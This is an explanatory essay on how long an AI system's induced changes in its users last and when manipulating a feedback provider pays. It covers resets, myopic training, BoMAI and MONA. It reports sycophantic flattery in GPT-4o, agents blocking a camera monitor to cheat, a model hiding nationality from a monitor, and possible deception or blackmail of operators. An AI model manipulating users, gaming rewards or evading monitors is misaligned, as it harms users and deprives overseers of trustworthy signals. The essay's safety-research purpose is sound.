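# How Long Induced Change Lasts and What Manipulating a Feedback Provider Is Worth

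## Episodes, resets and decay

Many AI systems learn from their users' reactions. A recommender system, which picks the next post or video in a feed, learns from clicks and watch time, and a chat assistant can learn from ratings. Such a system can raise its score by serving a person better, or by changing the person so that they react more warmly to service of the same or worse quality. How much the system gains by changing the person depends largely on how long the change lasts and whether the warmer reactions that follow ever count in the system's training.

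Developers usually do this training with reinforcement learning. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system's policy so that actions with high reward become more likely. The policy is a mapping from the situation the system faces to a response, or to the odds of each possible response. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training of ChatGPT in these terms. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI rates them against a set of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. In the version of GPT-4o released on April 25, 2025, one of those signals came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. The company's early assessment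 was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, and that the user ratings had probably contributed because people sometimes favour the more agreeable answer.

The feedback provider is the person whose clicks, ratings or approval supply the reward. Sometimes it is a simulated user, a program (often another language model) that stands in for a person during training or testing. The reward can also come from reactions that aren't explicit ratings. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model reads how a user reacted to an assistant and scores the reaction: 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 for needing adjustment, 0 for wrong, and no score if the reaction is unclear. In another version of the instructions, sarcasm, hedging and settling count as unclear. This sensible precaution catches only people who show that they are settling for less. Someone whose standards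 have really dropped is sincerely pleased, so their reaction still gets a high score.

### An assistant rated every Sunday

Suppose a user, Nora, asks a chat assistant every Sunday to review her week's spending and rates each answer out of ten. The assistant is trained on her ratings. If it does the job well, it finds the subscription she pays for twice, points out that she is behind on her savings target, and suggests a cut. She gives that review a seven because it is useful but a little unwelcome. The assistant could instead spend half the answer telling her that savings targets mostly make people anxious and that she in particular need not look so closely at her spending. She gives this thinner review a six. But if she believes the reassurance, she expects less the following Sunday and gives an ordinary review a nine.

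Each Sunday's exchange, with its rating, is one interaction. Nora's lowered standard is an induced change, meaning a shift in the feedback provider's preferences, beliefs or mood that the system caused. People's preferences also change on their own, and Nora might have tired of budgeting by March whatever the assistant told her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures influence against how the person's preferences would have developed had the system done nothing. In a similar case from the paper, Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her later satisfaction learns that soothing her worries satisfies her more than holding her to her plan, so it soothes them, and she ends up content with the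 diet she had set out to give up. Her contentment is real, but she might well have recoiled at the prospect when she made the request.

By the next Sunday, a bank statement or a frank friend may have brought back some of Nora's old standard. Retention is the share of an induced change that survives from one interaction to the next, and decay is the loss of the rest. If retention is one, Nora arrives next Sunday as reassured as she left. If it is one half, she has drifted halfway back and gives an ordinary review about an eight. If it is zero, she gives it the old seven. Researchers often have to assume a value for retention. In studies of recommenders, they do this with a preference-shift model, which describes how a user's preferences change in response to what the recommender shows. In studies of chat assistants, retention often depends on how someone set up the simulated user.

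Whether next week's nine counts toward this week's answer depends on how training groups interactions into episodes. An episode is the stretch of interactions whose rewards the training algorithm adds up to judge the actions taken in it. If every Sunday is its own episode, the algorithm compares a six with a seven and favors the answer that isn't reassuring. If an episode covers two Sundays and the change lasts, it compares fifteen with fourteen and favors the reassuring answer. The credit horizon is the number of later interactions whose rewards count in training for or against an action. It is zero when each Sunday is its own episode, and one for the first answer in a two-Sunday episode. Training with a credit horizon of zero is called myopic training. One can calculate the value of changing Nora from retention, the credit horizon, the point lost on the thin review, and the points that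 a reassured Nora adds.

### State boundaries and credit boundaries

When people who build these systems say that an episode "ends", they are referring to two events. In a computer game, the game returns to its opening position and the algorithm stops adding up points at the same time. With Nora, one can happen without the other.

A state boundary returns the person to their starting state. Suppose Nora is a simulated user, and the developer restarts the program from the same description before every Sunday. The reassurance then has no lasting effect, so retention is zero and an ordinary review earns a seven again. The reassuring answer loses a point and gains nothing in later weeks, even if training adds up the scores from a year of Sundays.

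A credit boundary prevents later ratings from being credited to earlier answers, but it does not undo the change in the person. Nora is still reassured the following Sunday and still gives a nine, but the algorithm credits that nine only to the answer she has just read. The previous week's reassuring answer is credited only with its original six, which is lower than the seven for the alternative, so such answers become rarer as training continues. Nora, however, still neglects her savings.

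*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains why breaking one link is enough. In its example, an algorithm selects content to get clicks. It has an incentive to control the user's opinions only if the content alters those opinions and the altered opinions affect the algorithm's objective. The paper's remedy is to change the objective so that the algorithm is rewarded for predicted clicks, using a prediction that leaves out the effect of any change in opinion. Opinions may still change under this design, but the algorithm is not rewarded for changing them.

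A full reset is any arrangement under which no induced change carries over. Substitution, which gives the assistant a fresh user every week, can achieve this as well as restoration can. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, propose something close to this called context swapping. Their technique rotates each learning system through several copies of its environment, so that a system that has altered one copy is in another when the benefit arrives. Substitution works as well as restoration for the assistant's score, but it is no better for Nora than a credit boundary, because she leaves as reassured as before. This matters most outside the laboratory, where users are people and can't be restarted like a program. Substitution among real users may also fall short of a full reset, because one assistant talks with many people and this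 week's fresh user may be someone the same policy reassured last week.

Credit boundaries are also hard to locate. Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, distinguishes the intuitive episode, the unit that a designer chooses to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user, from the incentivized episode, the span of time over which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. The length of training sets an outer limit. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, no consequence more than six months after an action can have influenced the updates. Within that limit, where credit stops depends on the details of the training procedure, so calling each Sunday's chat an episode does not ensure that credit stops when the chat ends.

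Some training methods make the line even harder to draw. The method in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) learns from follow-up messages in which real users ask for a better answer. Such messages make up 26.51% of all user messages in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with a chatbot. The method also has a language model summarize each user's conversation history into a persona, a description of that user's lasting preferences, which then guides the training. If the assistant talked Nora out of caring about her savings last month, her persona will presumably describe a woman who likes a light review, and training will favour light reviews for her. The induced change would then affect training through her persona, even if the method never credits an old answer with a new rating.

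### Incentives, accidents and good arguments

The incentive to manipulate is the extra credited reward a system can get by inducing change in the feedback provider instead of doing the task well. It is a property of the training setup and does not settle how the system behaves. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present when a behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive when it performs the behaviour. In these terms, restoring Nora every week makes the incentive absent, because her later ratings no longer rise. A credit boundary only hides the incentive, because her ratings still rise. A developer who changes the algorithm or lengthens the episode for an unrelated reason can then expose it.

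Developers do have reasons to look further ahead. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), an earlier OpenAI statement on the GPT-4o update, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. If later feedback counted, Nora's eventual regret about her savings would weigh against the reassurance, but her nines would also weigh in its favour.

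A system can manipulate people without any incentive to do so. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), language models trained on internet text seem to pick up manipulative ways of talking from the people who wrote it, so Nora's assistant might tell her not to worry simply because a lot of written advice does. In principle, even a system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance. A system may also fail to pursue an incentive because it lacks the data, training or ability. Carroll, Chan and colleagues still expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice, and changing those incentives could keep a system from settling on it. Carlsmith cautions that a model trained myopically, for example to collect gold coins within ten minutes, could come to pursue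 gold coins for all time if that goal does well enough in training. Cutting off credit therefore removes the direct pressure toward changing Nora, but the system could still change her.

Not every induced change is manipulation. Suppose the assistant points out an arithmetic error in Nora's savings plan, and she needs to save 200 a month rather than 300. She checks the sum, agrees, lowers her target, and rates later reviews more highly because they bring less bad news. The assistant caused this change, which may be permanent, but its advice was sound. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They distinguish it from rational persuasion, which succeeds only when the evidence holds up under the person's own scrutiny. *DISARM-ing the Hidden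 Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasizes concealment and defines AI manipulation as covertly steering what a user believes, feels or decides toward a goal the user does not know about. Correcting Nora's sum fits neither description, though reassuring her by playing on her anxiety to get a better rating would come close to both.

Nora might give a nine because she is well informed or because she has been lulled, and the rating does not distinguish the two cases. A state boundary would erase what she learned along with what the assistant talked her into. Carroll and colleagues, who gave the Alice example, observe that beneficial influence may be the main reason to have an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. High retention alone is therefore not evidence of manipulation, and a designer who drives it to zero makes the product less useful.

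Researchers disagree about whether an assistant like Nora's has an incentive to manipulate her. One position is that resets and myopic training each remove the incentive, because under either one the reassuring answer loses a point on Sunday and never regains it. Another is that manipulation increases reward when the change lasts, because people stay changed between interactions and training with a long enough credit horizon counts the later rewards. A third is that manipulation increases reward within one interaction anyway, because a reassured Nora may give the higher rating that same Sunday, before a reset or the end of the credit horizon.

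## How the payoff depends on how long the effect lasts

Nora's assistant loses one point on the Sunday when it reassures her instead of reviewing her spending properly. It gains two points on each later Sunday when she is still fully reassured. A short formula shows when reassuring her gains the assistant more than it loses. This is a simple homemade model, and its numbers are made up.

Let c be the reward the system gives up in the interaction where it manipulates instead of doing the task well. Let g be the reward that the induced change, at full strength, adds to a later interaction. With retention written as ρ, the next interaction earns an extra gρ, the one after it gρ², and the kth later interaction gρᵏ. The credit horizon is N. Many training algorithms also discount, which means that they multiply a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every interaction of delay. Compared with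 doing every interaction well, manipulating once is worth

V = −c + g·[γρ + (γρ)² + … + (γρ)ᴺ]

When γρ is below 1, the bracket adds up to γρ(1 − (γρ)ᴺ)/(1 − γρ).

For Nora, c is 1 and g is 2. With no decay, no discount and one later Sunday, V is −1 + 2 = 1, the difference between the fifteen and fourteen points in the two-Sunday episode. If half the change survives the week, V is −1 + 1 = 0 and the assistant gains nothing by reassuring her. With the same weekly decay, including a third Sunday in training raises V to 0.5.

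Carroll and colleagues call the cost c an opportunity cost, because a system that spends time influencing someone could have used that time to earn reward in the ordinary way. The system has an incentive to influence someone only if the later rewards exceed c before the horizon ends.

### From a full reset to no decay

When γ is 1, only forgetting weakens later rewards. Under a full reset, ρ is 0, so V is −c at every horizon. Myopic training sets N to 0, which also makes V equal to −c.

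With no decay, every later interaction adds the full g, so V is gN − c. This grows without limit as N grows, and manipulation is worthwhile once N exceeds c/g. A theorem by Carroll and colleagues covers a more general version of this case, in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and the change from one to the other is irreversible. If the best average reward is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough. The cost of making the change does not appear in their condition because a one-off cost becomes negligible when averaged over enough interactions.

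Partial decay removes that guarantee. The later gains shrink by the same proportion each time, and however many of them training counts, their sum stays below gρ/(1 − ρ). V therefore stays below gρ/(1 − ρ) − c. For this ceiling to be above zero, gρ must exceed c(1 − ρ), which means that

ρ > c/(c + g)

Below that threshold, a single manipulation loses reward at every horizon. The threshold depends only on the ratio of c to g. Nora's assistant gives up one point to gain two, so its threshold is one third. The threshold is one half if c equals g, and 0.9 if c is nine times g.

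The table uses a more expensive manipulation, with c = 3 and g = 1, for which the threshold is 0.75.

| Retention (ρ) | V with 20 later interactions | Limit of V as the horizon grows | Later interactions needed for V to turn positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3 | never |
| 0.5 | about −2 | −2 | never |
| 0.8 | about 0.95 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.95 | about 9.2 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 17 | none | 4 |

The payoff is much more sensitive to retention (ρ) when retention is high than when it is low. Raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 adds one point, while raising it from 0.95 to 1 adds almost eight. Manipulation therefore looks nearly twice as valuable with a simulated user who keeps all of the induced change between conversations as with one who loses 5% of it each time, although the two users would be hard to tell apart over a couple of conversations.

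Retention also determines how much the length of the episode matters. At ρ = 0.5, the first five later interactions provide 97% of the total payoff the change could ever produce, so a developer who extends the episode from five later interactions to five hundred barely alters the incentive. At ρ = 0.95, the first twenty provide only 64%.

### Discounting and the time between interactions

The discount and retention enter the formula only as a product, so discounting later rewards reduces the payoff in the same way as faster forgetting. With γ = 0.9, the retention needed in the table's example rises from 0.75 to about 0.83. At γ = 0.75 or below, even a permanent change yields no net gain.

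Retention is measured from one conversation to the next, so it also depends on how often the person comes back. Suppose a reassurance loses half its strength every week. Someone who talks to the assistant daily keeps about 91% of the effect between conversations, a weekly user keeps 50%, and a monthly user keeps about 5%. Using the figures in the table, the manipulation gains up to about 6.6 points with the daily user and loses points with the other two. The system can then gain most by changing its most frequent users, even if they are no easier to influence than anyone else.

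The choice of time unit can also distort measurements of decay. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) reports that yearly data gave economists biased estimates of how fast advertising wears off, because much of the fading happened within the year. A study that checks on people once a month could have the same problem measuring the effects of a chatbot they use every day.

### Advertising as an investment that wears out

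Economists have studied this trade-off since at least 1962, when Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow treated advertising as an investment in goodwill. *Optimal double control problem for a PDE model of goodwill dynamics* (2014) describes their goodwill as the part of demand created by current and past advertising, which depreciates at a constant rate. *The Effects of Advertising on Intraindustry Shifts in Demand* (Grabowski, 1977) defines the stock of goodwill in a given year as that year's advertising plus what remains of the previous year's stock. An advertisement from k years ago therefore has weight (1 − λ)ᵏ, where λ is the yearly depreciation rate, so 1 − λ corresponds to ρ. *The Discrete Nerlove-Arrow Model* (Artzrouni and Cassagnard, 2010) combines depreciation and the interest rate into a single factor, much as γ and ρ combine above. In that model, when each extra unit of goodwill earns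 less than the last, a firm with enough time ahead should build the stock until one more unit earns just enough to cover its own depreciation and interest. The threshold for manipulation has the same form. It compares gρ, the average gain per interaction if the system keeps renewing the change, with c(1 − ρ), the average cost per interaction of renewing it.

### When the system renews a change that has lapsed

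The formula so far gives the value of one manipulation, but a system that meets the same person repeatedly can manipulate them again. Suppose the change is all-or-nothing, so Nora is either reassured or has her old standard. If she is reassured, she returns to her old standard with probability 1 − ρ in each gap between meetings. Whenever she is reassured, the assistant reviews her spending properly, which raises its payoff by g. Otherwise it reassures her again, which lowers its payoff by c.

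Either way, Nora leaves the conversation reassured, so the chance that her old standard has returned by the next one is always 1 − ρ. Over a long run, this is also the share of interactions in which the assistant manipulates her. Its average gain per interaction is gρ − c(1 − ρ), which is positive when ρ is above the threshold c/(c + g) and negative when ρ is below it. Below the threshold, the best policy is never to manipulate, so the share drops to zero.

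The next table keeps c = 3 and g = 1. The last two columns cover a run of 21 interactions, in which the assistant stops manipulating once too few interactions remain for the gains to make up for the loss.

| Retention (ρ) | Long-run share of interactions spent manipulating | Long-run gain per interaction | Expected manipulations in 21 interactions | Expected gain over 21 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
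| 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 0% (once, at the start) | 1 | 1 | 17 |

As retention rises above the threshold, manipulation becomes more valuable but less frequent. Manipulation's share of interactions is highest just above the threshold, where it approaches g/(c + g). That is a quarter of interactions in this example and two thirds of Nora's Sundays.

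A simulation without decay is therefore misleading about both how often an assistant would manipulate users and how much it would gain. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on simulated users who never change back, while real users have a retention of 0.8. In a simulated run of 21 interactions, the developer would see one manipulation at the start and twenty good reviews afterwards. An assistant that had learned the best policy for real users would manipulate between three and four times and gain about a sixth as much. A reviewer who looked for manipulation only in first conversations would miss most of it. If the real retention were 0.5, the simulation would wrongly show that manipulation is worthwhile.

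The goodwill model has a similar pattern. Artzrouni and Cassagnard find that a firm with a long horizon should raise goodwill to a target level and then spend just enough to replace what fades. If goodwill hardly depreciates, the firm should spend at most once, in the first period. Spending also stops towards the end of the horizon. In their worked example of eight periods with 30% depreciation, the firm spends nothing in the last three because goodwill bought then would have too little time to earn back its price.

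Whether a trained system would stop in this way depends on how the horizon is defined. Carroll and colleagues distinguish an episode that ends after a fixed number of steps from a planner that always looks the same number of steps ahead. At ρ = 0.8, an assistant trained on fixed episodes should stop manipulating once fewer than seven later interactions remain. A system that always plans twenty interactions ahead never reaches that point, so it would keep renewing the change for as long as the person kept coming back.

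The exact shares depend on the assumption that the change lapses all at once. If it fades gradually and each manipulation restores it to full strength, the best regular schedule at ρ = 0.8 is one manipulation in every twelve interactions, or about 8% instead of 20%. At ρ = 0.95 it is one in fourteen, slightly more than the 5% in the table. Advertising researchers have debated a similar question about pulsing, which means alternating between higher and lower levels of advertising. *Pulsing Policies for Aggregate Advertising Models* (Feinberg, 1992) shows that the structure of several well-known models rules out pulsing as the best policy, regardless of the data. The timing of manipulation in a simulation could likewise result from how its designer modeled the user's forgetting. If renewing the change is worthwhile, a simulation with any gradual fading would still show repeated manipulation,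 while one without decay would show a single instance.

The all-or-nothing version also makes each manipulation a gamble, since Nora may have changed back by the following Sunday. The firm in *Optimum Advertising and Goodwill under Uncertainty* takes a similar gamble when it spends a known sum now for uncertain profits, and it advertises less if it dislikes risk. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the expected sum of rewards, so this uncertainty alone does not weaken the incentive. It may still make the strategy harder to learn, because the same reassurance works in some episodes and fails in others.

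### Fading that slows down

A single retention rate implies that a change loses the same fraction of its remaining strength in every gap. Real changes may not fade so evenly. Nora might forget most of the assistant's reassurance within days and yet keep a faint sense that budgeting isn't for her. To allow for this, divide the change into a lasting share a, which keeps a fraction s of its strength across each gap, and a fast-fading share 1 − a, which keeps a smaller fraction f. Without discounting, the value of one manipulation becomes

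V = −c + g·[(1 − a)·f(1 − fᴺ)/(1 − f) + a·s(1 − sᴺ)/(1 − s)]

If the lasting part never fades, s is 1 and the second term is simply aN.

Take c = 3 and g = 1 again, and suppose that 90% of the change halves in every gap while 10% is permanent. The fading part contributes at most 0.9 in total, while the permanent part adds 0.1 in every later interaction and so contributes nearly all the value over a long horizon. V turns positive at 22 later interactions and reaches 7.9 at 100. A researcher who measured only the first gap would find 55% of the change left. If they assumed a constant rate, they would wrongly conclude that manipulation is never worthwhile, because 0.55 is below the threshold of 0.75 and the limit of V would be about −1.8.

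The lasting part does not have to be permanent. If it keeps 99% of its strength across each gap, V still has a limit, but that limit is about 7.8. The change also does not have to separate into two parts. Suppose the share left after k gaps is 1/(k + 1): half remains after one gap, a third after two and a quarter after three. The change eventually fades to almost nothing, but so slowly that its total contribution grows without limit. In this example, manipulation becomes worthwhile once there are at least 30 later interactions, even though only about 3% of the original change is left by the 30th.

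Advertising analysts face the same difficulty. According to HispanicAd's *Are we underestimating the long-term effects of advertising?*, models in which an advertisement's effect halves within weeks capture its short-term results, but those results rarely cover the cost of the advertising. Some analysts therefore add a second effect to the model that fades more slowly. This is reasonable if a lasting effect exists, but short sales records do little to constrain this addition, so people who want to justify an advertising budget can adjust it. Estimates of lasting influence from AI systems have the same weakness when they rest on a brief follow-up, because early measurements capture the part that fades quickly, while the long-term value depends mostly on what remains.

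### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no limit on how much a person can change, but on a ten-point scale Nora's nine can rise by only one point, however much the assistant reassures her. *Assessing the effect of advertising expenditures upon sales* (2018) lists similar extensions of the goodwill model, including advertisements that wear out and a limit on the number of potential customers. When an effect wears out, a longer horizon can reduce the incentive to influence. Carroll and colleagues construct an example in which influence loses points for two steps, then earns many, but one fewer with every further step. Influence isn't worthwhile over five steps, becomes worthwhile over six to fifteen, and stops being worthwhile at sixteen. In the simple formula, by contrast, V can only rise as N grows.

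People may also notice the manipulation and resist it. With ρ = 0.8 and twenty later interactions, one manipulation is worth about 0.95. If the person sees through it one time in ten and then takes a point off every later rating, V falls to about −1.4. The drop is this large because the distrust lasts while the persuasion fades, so a complete calculation also needs a retention rate for distrust.

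Manipulation can also bring an immediate gain and a later loss, which makes c and g both negative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, where a misleading headline wins a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned with later recommendations. A myopic recommender then has an incentive to use clickbait, and a longer horizon can remove that incentive by including the later disappointment.

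Users who leave could matter more than any of this. If people stop using the system at the same rate whatever it does, their departures work like a further discount. If manipulation drives them away, the system loses their ordinary ratings as well as the extra points. Nora gives a good review a seven, so an assistant that never manipulates her earns 140 points from her over the next twenty Sundays. At a retention of one half, reassuring her once gains about one point in total, and a chance of less than 1% that the thin review makes her quit would cancel that gain. If the change were permanent, the chance would have to be about 22% to cancel the gain. These losses count only if training treats a missing rating as a loss. An algorithm that averages the ratings it receives would get no more from Nora and would go on learning from the users who liked being reassured.

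## The case for resets and myopic training

Under a full reset or myopic training, the assistant loses a point by changing Nora and never regains it, whether it uses flattery, a false claim about savings targets or a method nobody has thought of yet.

Supporters of this approach say its main strength is that it doesn't depend on anyone recognizing manipulation. Developers usually stop a system from misbehaving by noticing the misbehaviour and changing the reward. Manipulation is hard to recognize because researchers define it in different ways and Nora's ratings don't reveal it. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, who helped develop a training method called MONA, start from the more pessimistic assumption that AI systems will do bad things and people won't be able to tell when. To cut the link between interactions, a developer only has to know where one ends and the next begins.

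Penalizing misbehaviour can also make it harder to find. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. If a developer penalized every answer that a filter flagged as flattering, Nora's assistant could learn the kinds of flattery that the filter misses. Cutting the link removes the later reward for learning them.

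### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out this idea in detail for a hypothetical agent that could seize control of its reward by gaining power over people. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), puts a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the agent displays text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent chooses actions to maximize its total reward in the current episode and ignores later episodes.

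The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is closed. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. There is also a time limit. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it and the door locks again. The agent can therefore affect the outside world only through an operator who has left the room. By then, all the rewards it is trying to maximize are fixed, so a plan to gain money or influence outside would not increase them. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) keeps the same room and door rule.

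This design does not reset the operator. Someone the agent has persuaded of something stays persuaded after leaving and may return in the same state for the next episode. But the agent gets no credit for anything that happens after the operator leaves through the door, so even a retention of one would give it no reason to seek a lasting effect.

The agent also has to learn that outside effects bring it no reward, and its experience might not teach it this. It could conclude that its reward is the number the operator types, or the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit everything the agent has seen. But an agent that believes the second might expect more reward from tricking the operator into starting some process outside that later alters the memory.

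Cohen and colleagues respond by making the agent favour theories that need little memory. A theory in which the outside world stands still during an episode has to represent only the room, so it needs less memory than one in which outside events affect the current reward. The agent multiplies a theory's initial probability by a factor β, between 0 and 1, for every extra unit of memory the theory can use during an episode. As β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent will eventually settle permanently on theories in which its reward does not depend on outside events that it caused.

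The proof rests on demanding assumptions. The true description of the world must be among the theories the agent considers, so the algorithm needs far too much computation to run. The proof also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer, and that accurate theories tying reward to outside events need more memory than the true one. Cohen and colleagues support this last assumption with a rough check of a public leaderboard, where the better-performing programs used more memory in larger environments. The result also holds only in the limit. For the early episodes, they argue informally that the agent will quickly learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. BoMAI does remain useful, since they prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions.

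The agent still has a reason to influence the operator during an episode, because it adds up rewards over all its steps. It could win the operator's trust early and collect higher rewards until the door opens. The sealed room may even help it, since an operator who wants a second opinion has to end the episode to get one. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can judge. They consider this deception recoverable because, once people discover that a solution was faulty, better-informed operators can return and ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal. Recovery depends on someone finding the fault, and a lasting change in the operators' beliefs would make that less likely, even though the agent earns nothing from the change.

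They worry more about blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They argue that this threat would not be very credible, because the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could choose to do nothing after leaving.

### Rewarding a forecast

BoMAI can still plan across the steps of an episode. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, shortens the horizon to a single step, which might be one turn of a conversation. A purely short-sighted agent would be poor at tasks where early steps matter only because of what follows. MONA therefore adds a second reward, called approval, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. Training maximizes

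immediate reward + approval

for each step separately. The overseer has to give the approval without observing what the step led to. If Nora's assistant suggests moving her savings to an account that pays more interest, an overseer who thinks this is good advice can reward it at once, and nobody has to wait a year for the interest.

Farquhar and colleagues use the test from *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* to show what this changes. The test identifies things that an action can affect and that in turn affect the reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later state and reward in the episode qualifies. Under MONA, only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval do. The agent still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of the current step, but not to prepare the overseer to think well of later ones.

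They tested this in a simulated world called Camera Dropbox. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid that contains two boxes and has a hole in one corner. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box and stop. However, the agent earns a point for every box and loses 0.01 for each step, in episodes of up to 50 steps. It can therefore score higher by blocking the camera's view with one box and then getting both boxes into the hole. Even 50 steps subtract only half a point, which is less than the second box earns. Like reassuring Nora, blocking the camera earns nothing at the time but makes a lasting change that raises later reward.

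The researchers set the approval for each move to its value for an agent that does the task as intended. They then varied the horizon from one step, which is MONA, to the whole episode, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The one-step agent did the task properly, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made blocking the camera take two or three boxes, the cheating appeared only at longer horizons. This matches the payoff formula, in which a manipulation that takes more effort needs more later interactions to be worthwhile.

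The researchers also trained a small neural network on the task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data they released:

| Training | Blocks the camera and cheats | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also worked on a network that cheated every time at the start of training. Training removed the cheating, so the method can correct an agent that already cheats as well as keep one from discovering how.

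These results are strong, but the case was very favourable because the approval came from a known correct solution and the agent could not influence it. A human overseeing Nora's assistant would have no such solution to consult and could be misled.

Heath, an independent researcher, made the overseer more realistic by replacing the perfect approval with a learned one. The reward was one model's estimate of how likely a move was to belong to intended behaviour, minus another model's estimate of how likely it was to belong to cheating. The best run had no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, as the runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The absence of cheating is weak evidence, because an agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn to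 cheat at it. This overseer also needed a model of cheating, although the supposed advantage of the approach was that it didn't need one.

### Two meanings of "myopic"

Researchers use "myopic training" in two ways. For some, training is myopic if the reward for an action doesn't depend on the action's actual effects. For others, it is enough that the agent's learning algorithm passes no reward back from later steps to earlier ones. Under this second definition, an overseer may watch everything that happens, decide which steps deserve credit, and score each step separately. Scoring in hindsight is attractive because it is much easier to judge advice after seeing how it worked out.

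It also allows manipulation to be rewarded again. Suppose Nora scores all of the past year's answers in December, and the algorithm trains on each answer using only that answer's score, so the credit horizon is formally zero. If the assistant reassured her in January and she is still reassured, she may look back on that answer as the start of a pleasant year and give it a nine. Her score then credits the January answer for its effect on her, which the algorithm was not allowed to do.

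Farquhar and colleagues found this problem in an experiment with made-up loan applications. A language model first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on that summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for references to nationality missed this. Under MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

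The researchers then changed the source of the approval. They gave each summary to a separate model that was not being trained, let that model make the decision, and used the result to score the summary. Training was still limited to one step at a time, but the summaries began to convey nationality again. Myopic training therefore did not prevent the two-step trick once the score for the first step depended on the outcome of the second.

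Judging actions by forecasts is safer only if the overseer forecasts the right thing. *MONA* includes a proof that if approval perfectly forecasts the future reward an optimal agent would collect, the one-step agent behaves optimally for that reward over the full horizon. This is good if the reward is sound, but for Nora's assistant it would restore the incentive to manipulate. An overseer who correctly predicts next Sunday's ratings would score the two answers as the two-Sunday episode does, so training would favour reassurance even though it optimised only the current Sunday's score.

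Farquhar and colleagues see a similar danger in asking a prediction market to supply the approval. In the loan example, traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, without anyone telling the overseer that the reward comes from cheating. Farquhar and colleagues list a range of ways to produce approval. In the safest, the overseer asks whether a step would help with the overseer's own plan. At the other extreme, the agent plays out the whole episode and the approval is the actual reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. They expect it will often be best for the overseer to predict how useful a step is without seeing what the agent does next.

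To block manipulation over several steps, the approval has to reflect what the overseer now thinks is good for Nora, and it can't depend on her later reactions or a forecast of them. The overseer does not have to recognize the reassurance as manipulation, but does have to see that it won't help her save.

Some critics doubt that this protection would survive on difficult tasks. Suppose an assistant writes a course on personal finance one lesson at a time, and the whole course would persuade its readers never to question the assistant. To judge the first lesson well, the overseer has to imagine the later ones. Lessons imagined in enough detail could be persuasive too, but if the overseer imagines them only vaguely, the approval may be too crude to train a good course. Defenders reply that people can often judge whether a step is reasonable without predicting everything that follows, and that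 an overseer with AI assistance could be more capable than the agent being trained. The experiments with MONA don't settle this dispute because none of them had a human overseer whom the agent could persuade.

### What a short horizon costs

The payoff formula applies to helpful changes as well as harmful ones. Suppose the assistant spends one Sunday teaching Nora to read her bank statements. She finds the lesson dull and gives it a six, but she gets more out of later reviews and gives them nines. The numbers are the same as for the reassurance, so a purely myopic learner loses a point by teaching her and gets no credit for the higher ratings that follow.

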